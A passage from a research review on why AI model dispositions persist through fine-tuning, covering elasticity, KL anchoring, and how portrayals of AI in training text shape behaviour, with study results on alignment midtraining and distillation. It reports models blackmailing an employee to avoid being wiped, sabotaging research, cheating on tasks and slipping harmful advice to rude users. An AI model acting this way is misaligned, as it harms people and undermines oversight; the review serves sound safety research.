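Here |D| is the size of a dataset, ΔKL is the change in the model's divergence from that dataset, and F is the same for both datasets. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used a billion, new data that moves the model 0.001 nats further from the pretraining text would move it about 1 nat further from the alignment text.

The proof assumes that the model learns from all three datasets as a single mixture, although in practice it trains on them in sequence. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of responses, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation.

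One experiment tested models' resistance to fine-tuning by saving three versions of each model at successive points in the process. Later versions were then trained on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets, training loss was lower when a later version learned from an earlier one. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the earlier versions' outputs may simply have been easier to learn.

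To test whether fine-tuned models return to their pretrained behaviour, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the second stage taught the opposite behaviour directly, so these results don't show whether the scores fell because of a pull towards pretrained behaviour or because of ordinary learning. Larger models might also learn the new data faster.

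Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a test that partly avoids this problem. They trained models to answer safely, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, and faster if the earlier safety data had been repetitive. This suggests that models can return to their earlier behavior without training on opposing data, and that the variety of the alignment data matters as well as its size.

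Returning to earlier behaviour can also improve a model. When Huang and colleagues made models misaligned and then trained them on harmless answers, a few training steps removed most of the misalignment. Elasticity therefore moves a model back toward whatever it did before fine-tuning, good or bad.

Their mathematical account gives a different reason for the return. In its simplest form, a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the share s of aligned replies in proportion to

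`s(1 − s) · (a − b) · (p − π)`

where π is the model's current set of probabilities for the next word and p is the set in the training data. The other two sets, a and b, are the model's probabilities in replies that turn out to be aligned and in those that don't. To combine the last two brackets, multiply the differences word by word and add up the results. The part that contains π is what they call the rebound force, and it opposes the model's current tendency.

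This formula has no separate term for the pretraining corpus, although pretraining helped determine the current probabilities. If a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own text, p equals π and the expected change is zero, so by this account a self-training loop does not automatically pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The formula applies to small amounts of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers couldn't measure the forces directly in large models, so their experiments show only that the models behaved as the theory predicts.

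They also found an effect that Ji and colleagues' account doesn't explain. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the behaviour was back near its original rate, and then repeated the original training. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, even though they started the last stage with similar scores. So two models can show a bias equally often but differ in how easily further training would increase it.

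Pretraining also does little to anchor a model against some kinds of fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models developed emergent misalignment regardless of which of four pretraining mixtures they started from.

How far a model returns to its pretrained behaviour seems to depend on the examples used in further training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on different selections of 3,000 harmless examples from the same dataset. Some selections contained the examples that called for the largest changes to the model's weights, often because they required short answers where the model would have written long ones. After training on these, harmful requests succeeded against the Qwen model 18% of the time, up from 2%. With examples that called for medium-sized changes, the rate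 was 6%.

The examples that called for large changes also left both models closer to their pretrained versions than those that called for medium changes, as elasticity predicts. But the Llama model remained much closer to its safety-trained version, with a divergence of 0.14 from that version and 0.51 from the pretrained one. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, and found only modest correlations, confined to the final layer. None of these elasticity experiments measured cognitive biases or gender gaps, so it is unclear how much elasticity explains why such biases persist.

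## Do human portrayals of AI become lasting dispositions of AI models?

The biases in the last section came from text about people, but human text also describes AI systems, often as machines that deceive their makers, resist being switched off or seize power. A model learns from this text to predict what an AI would do, and developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant. If the model then acts like the AIs in its training text, the descriptions have helped cause the behavior they describe. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in 2025 and called it self-fulfilling misalignment. He still calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

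Anchoring can preserve dispositions learned from human portrayals of AI because the reference model was trained on the same text. *Alignment Pretraining* defines a model's alignment prior as how likely it is, before post-training, to act in aligned or misaligned ways when asked to play an AI assistant. If the reference model inherits a bad alignment prior, a KL penalty will tend to preserve it wherever the reward is neutral. Any pretraining text that developers reuse in later rounds will continue to expose the model to the portrayals that produced that prior.

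### How much text is about AI

Nobody has a good count of how much training text portrays AI, and the figures vary widely because they measure different things. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It removed any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a fictional rogue machine such as HAL 9000, or that used a technical term such as "transformer". It also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous", even if the two were unrelated. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. One discarded podcast passage mostly advertised a course on networking. The share of text that shows AI behaving badly is therefore probably much smaller than 9.3%.

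Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched Dolma, a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, for exact phrases such as "the chatbot said" and found 1,415 occurrences, or about one per 1.8 billion tokens. This is far below the total amount of writing about AI, since most of that writing doesn't use those phrases.

The phrase counts are more useful for comparing stages of training. "As an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, an older corpus of 383 billion tokens, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma. In the conversations that developers used to fine-tune the OLMo 2 models, it appears about 2,660 times per billion tokens. Pretraining text mostly describes AIs from the outside, while fine-tuning data trains the model to respond as one. The hypothesis holds only if the pretraining text about AIs affects how the model behaves when it responds as an AI.

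### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, which appeared in January 2026, reports the first controlled test of that link. Its researchers, led by Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. Each full run cost about $35,000. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

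- The ordinary model read unfiltered text.
- The filtered model read text from which the filter had removed AI discourse. Repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- The negative model read unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of its training data.
- The positive model read the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI chooses the aligned action.

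The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots. They also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own values. The misaligned action always offers something that would help with many different goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published work on AI safety. For 2,671 of them, the researchers generated thousands of matching synthetic documents per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so that they could see whether any effect carried over. The models chose misaligned actions at these rates before post-training:

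| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the ordinary and filtered models is the best evidence that existing human text has an effect, because neither model was trained on synthetic documents. The gap is slightly larger on the held-out scenarios. But the filter removed neutral and technical writing about AI as well as hostile writing, so the comparison doesn't show that negative portrayals were responsible.

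A model can also score close to 45% without having learned any view about AI. The researchers presented every scenario with the options in both orders, so a model that picks at random, or always picks the first option, scores 50%. They report that the ordinary model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which would have pulled its score towards 50% regardless of its training data and may account for part of the gap.

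The negative documents had a small effect on the matching scenarios and none on the held-out ones. The positive documents had a much larger effect, which extended to the held-out scenarios. However, those scenarios had the same format and covered similar dangers, so they were a fairly weak test of generalization.

Fictional role models worked much less well than the synthetic documents. In one variation, the researchers midtrained a model on public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. In another, they used stories about a virtuous being known only by a special token. The rewritten stories did worse even though they contained about 880 million tokens, compared with about 500 million for the synthetic documents. The researchers suggest that the synthetic documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the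 test, or that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. They didn't run the same comparison with stories about bad AIs, but the result still gives some reason to doubt the popular worry that science fiction is the main source of bad dispositions in AI models.

### What remains after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The researchers also trained some versions on synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only during an extra billion tokens of training at the end. This table gives the rates of misaligned choices before and after post-training. For the last two columns, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

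| Training text | Before, matching scenarios | After, matching scenarios | After, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 21% | 15% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 38% |
| Negative, at the end | 74% | 43% | 38% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 13% |
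| Positive, at the end | 1% | 9% | 9% |

About two thirds of the gap between the ordinary and positive models remained after post-training. The gap between the ordinary and filtered models shrank from 14 percentage points to 6, so less than half of the effect of naturally occurring text remained.

The model that read negative documents throughout does not fit the hypothesis well. It began slightly worse than the ordinary model and ended up clearly better. The researchers point to earlier work suggesting that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to remove. But the models that read negative documents late ended up worse than the ordinary model, so this explanation would have to depend on timing. The researchers also have no clear explanation for why the rate for the model that read negative documents throughout fell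 early in midtraining, when the proportion of those documents had not changed. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may have played a part.

Post-training also made some well-behaved models worse. The rate for the model trained on positive documents at the end rose from 1% to 9%. The researchers attribute such increases to safety data that covered misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, but hardly covered deception or power-seeking by the AI. That gap in the data also limits what the experiment can show about persistence, because a disposition that post-training barely addresses has a good chance of surviving.

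Stronger conventional training can apparently work as well as the positive documents. On the same test with the same prompt, the publicly available OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose misaligned actions 8% of the time on the matching scenarios and 4% on the held-out ones. Training on web text therefore doesn't always produce a rate as high as the ordinary model's 34%.

If a model behaves badly because it has read that AIs do, telling it that it is an AI should make its behavior worse. The results for the ordinary and filtered models fit this prediction. Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the ordinary model's rate of bad behavior from 35% to 41% on the matching scenarios and from 29% to 39% on the held-out ones, while the filtered model's rate rose by only about one point on each. But on the matching scenarios, the same sentence lowered the rate from 17% to 13% for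 OLMo 2 and from 44% to 30% for Llama 2. Those models had probably learned from their own post-training that an AI assistant behaves well.

An early draft of the study reported that harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice and programming questions returned the ordinary and negative models to roughly their rates before post-training, which would have been a clear case of elasticity. When the researchers repeated the test with 728 million tokens and a slightly different mixture of questions, the models generally kept their post-training rates. The published version reports no evidence of elasticity in this setting.

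The experiment also leaves open whether anchoring helped the dispositions persist. DPO's reference model, normally a copy of the model from the start of DPO, acts as an anchor. The researchers used the same penalty strength in every run, a value of 5 taken from the OLMo 3 recipe. The differences between models survived post-training with this anchor, but they might have survived without it too.

### A test on a reasoning model

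In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another on the same amount of negative documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

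On the two-option scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the positive model best and the negative model worst. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the held-out scenarios.

The models did not keep this order in tests less similar to the documents. One group of tests used conversations, including difficult ethical trade-offs, real ChatGPT exchanges that tend to produce deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The positive model did better on blackmail and the negative model did better on the ethical trade-offs, but they scored about the same on the other conversation tests. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

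The researchers also tested the models as agents, which take actions instead of only answering. For instance, they measured whether a model secretly broke rules or cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. The positive model did best on tests of falsified logs and collusion between agents, and worst on a test that involved checking long documents. The three models' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

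The conversation results suggest that reading about misalignment may help, whichever choice the fictional AI makes. OpenAI proposes that the documents make alignment failures more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training. This would fit the awkward result for the earlier negative model. OpenAI also says the documents might teach models to recognise when someone is testing them, in which case the scores would improve without any change in how the models behave outside tests.

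The two studies agree on scenarios that resemble the documents, and only OpenAI tested very different ones, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining* weren't capable enough for realistic agent tests, so the researchers had them answer by picking one of two letters. OpenAI's models reasoned before they answered, which gave training on reasoning more chance to affect the result. Their post-training also lacked the safety examples and the DPO stage. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show whether size, reasoning or the type of post-training weakened the effect.

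Only *Alignment Pretraining* tested the removal of ordinary text about AI. All three of OpenAI's models had been through standard pretraining, so each would have had any disposition that ordinary web text produces. OpenAI's test shows that training such a model on 340 million extra tokens made little consistent difference, though OpenAI notes that more tokens or a different kind of document might do more. The test doesn't show what the model would have been like if it had never read about rogue AIs.

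### How easily later training overrides a portrayal

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers, and readers had warned that such writing could bring about what it describes. (Some of the test scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* come from *AI 2027*.)

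Part of the argument is based on how current assistants behave. Claude acts mostly like the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, and hardly at all like the Terminator. Like its developer, it shows more concern for animal welfare than is typical of internet text. The AI Futures Project thinks Claude's misbehavior, such as flattering users, comes more often from what post-training rewarded than from the text in its pretraining data.

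The group also expects reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to matter more over time. It thinks this training will produce a drive to succeed and acquire power, even though the tasks come from seemingly value-neutral fields such as mathematics and programming. It cites a forecast that such training would grow from 1–10% of computing power to 50% by 2026, but acknowledges knowing of no formal argument that links a training stage's share of computing power to its share of a model's values.

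One reader objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining when it meets a situation unlike anything in post-training. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence against this. The two-option scenarios are meant to test how a model responds to such situations, but they are only hypothetical.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the argument more firmly. According to the AI Futures Project, researchers trained Claude on invented documents that described it either as constantly exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored or as never doing so. The model trained on documents describing exploitation cheated more on a hard task. Some of this tendency remained after reinforcement learning that taught only the correct answer format. Every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour reduced it sharply, although a slight increase in cheating remained in one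 condition.

This fits the odds formula. A reward for formatting does not depend on whether the model cheats, so it does not push the model to cheat less, while a reward that depends on conduct can remove much of the habit. How much pretraining matters relative to post-training may therefore vary between dispositions, depending on whether post-training rewards or penalises them.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much opposition is enough. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents in which the clerks follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents in which the clerks maximise profit. The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and 190 million tokens of these documents. The researchers then trained the models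 to follow instructions and gave them 8,192 examples of the crew-assignment task, in all of which fairness and profit led to the same choice.

When the researchers tested cases where the charter and profit led to different choices, the models usually chose as the clerks in their training documents did. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The portrayals of AI clearly became dispositions in this case, because later training had not settled which of the two the models would follow.

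The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. The other 98% were compatible with both motives, so only those 164 examples favoured either one. The first model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

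Reinforcement learning weakened the portrayal's effect even without contrary examples. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the model then learned the task by imitation, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement. The reward was meant to be neutral, since fairness and profit again led to the same choice, yet the models came to favour profit. The reward may have favoured profit in practice, because finding the cheapest crew is simpler than applying several rules in order and so may have produced more right answers. Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation. When allowed to reason, the charter model often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

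These results apply equally to good and bad portrayals. If a model has picked up a bad disposition from stories about AI, a few well-chosen examples may remove it, but only if someone has noticed it and can write examples that oppose it. For the same reason, good portrayals offer little protection if even a small part of the later training favours bad behaviour.

Most of the evidence comes from one simple task with neutral subject matter, and most conditions were run only once. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have more effective methods. They also cite Anthropic research in which documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour as an agent, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Whether a portrayal lasts may depend on how well later training agrees with it.

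### Characters that a model can play

A model can learn a character from its training text without behaving like that character by default. Šekrst found this in small base models, which have not been through post-training. One of them, a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters, sometimes wrote in the first person as an AI, but 74% of those passages came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When asked a plain question, it wrote as an AI less than 1% of the time.

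Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of replies in the AI voice from 2% to 31%. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, the share fell to 7%. These results suggest that the conversation format prompts the model to take the role of assistant, and that the model can still take other roles. The study examined what models say about their own consciousness and didn't measure misaligned behaviour.

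Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is a well-documented case of such a role. It became notorious for its apparent sincerity and its unusual attitude to people. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but by then users had posted their conversations with Sydney on social networks, and bloggers and journalists had written about them. This material then entered the training data of later models.

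In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked 12 models from five companies to write children's fables about animals, with hidden messages about topics such as how humans and AIs might live together. They collected 4,536 texts under three conditions: no instructions about character, Bing's original instructions, and only the words "You are Sydney". Later models could imitate Sydney from those three words. They also copied its habit of repeating nearly identical phrases, which Milička and Bednářová think came from a badly chosen setting for how the original system selected words. If they are right, a technical fault in one model became a character trait that other models could reproduce because it had been passed on through human writing.

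The persona appeared because the researchers asked for it. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet received Bing's original instructions, it replied that it was Claude, not Sydney, but wrote the fable anyway. The collection shows that a portrayal can remain in the training data long after its source is gone, and that a short prompt can get a model to reproduce it. It gives no evidence that Sydney affects how these models behave when nobody mentions the name.

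Characters who aren't AIs can affect the assistant as well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none containing an AI, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser responds by slipping harmful suggestions into friendly answers. The researchers then had another model play a user who asked the fine-tuned assistant for help with everyday problems. When the user became rude, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, so a developer who tested it only with polite users would have missed the problem.

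The assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters answered a certain phrase by talking about bees, and dismissive characters by talking about crows. After training on these stories, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees. When a prompt made it play an unhelpful character, it took on more of the habits of unhelpful people.

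This makes it harder to solve the problem by filtering out text about AI. Such a filter would leave in every story about a capable, polite adviser who turns on people after an insult, and that character may influence an assistant more than HAL 9000 does. However, *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned finished assistants on a small, concentrated set of stories and tested them without further post-training. It shows that a trait can pass from a human character to an assistant, but not that the trait would survive the training that normally follows pretraining.

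## What can remove a disposition that anchoring preserves?

To remove a disposition that an anchor preserves, developers have to change the selection pressure, the starting model or the corpus. Anthropic has published a detailed account of trying this on models that blackmailed people in tests.

### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in staged ethical dilemmas. In one test, a model handling a company's email had the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the emails that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe it, with company leaders' approval, and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair, often reasoning that they couldn't serve their goal if they were wiped.

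Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, training in other skills might have had harmful side effects, or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They think the gap was largely responsible. The safety data for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools, whereas in the tests the model could read and send email. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

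Two experiments support this explanation. In one, researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, and changed the AI's name in the scenario. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Safety training had apparently shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how AIs behave.

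The other experiment changed that general idea directly. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on a generic set of chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one given the same fine-tuning without the stories. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

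Neither experiment shows where the original expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned them from science fiction, but this is an inference. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail even if the tendency came from news reports, AI safety research or accounts of human blackmailers. The filtering experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* is more direct evidence that existing text about AI matters, but it didn't separate fiction from other text about AI.

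The evidence against the other explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received no special treatment. But that reinforcement learning used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is little evidence about whether training in mathematics or programming had contributed to the problem.

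### Changing what training favours

Anthropic first tried training on situations very similar to its tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use those means. They then varied the training data and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

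| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Replies that avoid the misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Removing every bad example had surprisingly little effect. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a model copies its training data exactly, so a perfect filter would eliminate a disposition unless the retained text brought it back. A real model has to generalise from the training scenarios to the test scenarios, and it didn't do this reliably from examples of good conduct alone.

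To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its role, be transparent and respect human decisions. They removed these instructions before training on the replies, so the model learned to reason this way without them. These datasets had no hidden reasoning, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the reply itself.

The advice dataset was less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asked how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declined to recommend a number, suggested faster approval procedures, and said that the people responsible for the grid should decide.

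The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had not improved results on that kind of assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it hides a problem without doing much to solve it.

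Developers can also broaden the situations in which the reward applies. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests. The tools were no use for these requests, but misbehaviour in the tests fell somewhat faster with the additions. This fits the idea that the original safety training had not carried over to situations involving tools.

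### Changing the starting model

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing what the model expected before it learned to act as an assistant. They trained it on stories about admirable AIs and on documents that discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When they varied the amount of text, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

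Many of the stories described how the AI set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in ordinary but difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

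The benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers put four versions of a small Claude model through the same kind of harmlessness training. One had received only generic fine-tuning, and three had first been trained on the documents. Training on the documents and then using reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

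However, this reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating. They also note that their tests cover a limited set of situations, they worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and other developers may get different results. They don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats with the same content.

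After training on the documents, the model also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the repair may therefore apply only while the model is acting as Claude. The test with other names had suggested the same about the earlier safety training.

Experiments on open models show a similar benefit from teaching principles before examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on 41 million tokens of documents about a written specification of good behaviour. The specification explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the specification. Misaligned behaviour in tests like Anthropic's fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from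 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

The documents made the most difference when the models had few conversations to learn from. With enough examples that included reasoning, one of the models reached nearly zero misbehaviour even without the documents. After training on a specification that contained only rules, some models reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful acts. In the older Qwen model, explaining the values behind the rules cut this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%.

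Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found much less persistence in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the two models scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they both scored about 52%.

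Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results may differ from those in *Alignment Pretraining* because of the order of training, since they added documents to a model that could already follow instructions. But in an experiment they describe that began with a base model, ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning did not. The kind of later training may therefore matter as well as the order, though these were small experiments on one model.

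OpenAI, which used fictional scenarios in place of a constitution and left out safety training, found no consistent benefit in tests unlike the documents.

### Replacing or combining reference models

Developers can anchor training to a different model that shows the disposition less often, instead of repairing the starting model. But the penalty then also pulls the trained model towards the new reference model's other dispositions, some of which may be worse.

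A compromise is to use several references. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum for a weighted sum of KL penalties. It is the same as the optimum for a single penalty towards a combined reference, which for two models is

`π_combined(y|x) = π_1(y|x)^w · π_2(y|x)^(1−w) / F(x)`

Here w is the weight on the first model, and F makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a weighted geometric mean, so a very low probability in either model greatly lowers the combined probability. If only two replies are possible, and the two models agree with the falsehood 5% and 0.1% of the time, equal weights give a combined rate of 0.7%.

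The paper also analyses a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained model. With this penalty, the combined reference is the ordinary average, or 2.6% in the example. A reply remains possible if any reference gives it, whereas the usual penalty allows only replies that every reference gives. The usual penalty is therefore better at removing a fault that only one reference has, but it also suppresses good replies that only one reference gives.

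If both references agree with 5% of falsehoods, either method keeps the rate at 5%. Combining references helps only when they have different faults. Some biases differ between models, as Itzhak and colleagues found for the framing effect. But models that learned from similar human text may share many faults, and averaging cannot remove those. The paper on combining references is theoretical and doesn't examine how often models share faults.

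### Removing a behaviour before distillation

Even training a model to match a clean reference may change only how it behaves, leaving the old behaviour easy to restore. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero.

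The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned it on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A model with random initial weights, trained to match the same oracle, learned Korean only about as fast as the oracle. Models that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction showed similar results. A low KL divergence from a good reference therefore doesn't show that the weights have lost a behaviour.

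Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also tested a more practical method. They suppressed the unwanted ability in an existing model (the teacher), then used distillation to train a new model (the student) to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. The student kept most of the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one. Because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than the actual next words, developers don't need to filter the distillation text.

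Training a new model takes a lot of compute. UNDO, a version that needs less, partly damages the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repairs it by distillation. More damage makes relearning slower but increases the compute needed for repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

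The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by almost five points, and other methods made a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little text for distillation.

These experiments tested abilities, which may be harder to relearn than dispositions. A fresh model needs a lot of data to learn Korean but might need only a few examples to start agreeing with falsehoods. A student also copies whatever dispositions its teacher shows on the distillation text, so starting the student with random weights doesn't remove a disposition that developers haven't suppressed in the teacher.

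### Filtering the corpus or adding to it

Retained human text sets a minimum level for a disposition, which developers can lower by removing examples of the disposition from that text. Adding good examples also lowers it, but it takes many of them. If 5% of the relevant text shows agreement with falsehoods, developers have to add four times the original amount of text, all without such agreement, to bring the share down to 1%.

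The results in *Alignment Pretraining* don't follow this arithmetic. Adding good examples, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering out text about AI did. Doing both gave about the same result as adding examples alone. The researchers suggest that many of the added documents helped because they showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model that has read almost nothing about AIs in such situations may not recognise what is wrong with the harmful option.

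Adding documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points compared with the ordinary model, while filtering lowered them by about one point. The researchers still see a use for filtering when the information itself is a risk, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. It also reports that filtering for text quality unexpectedly made the model's writing more toxic.

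### When bad data makes a trait easier to remove

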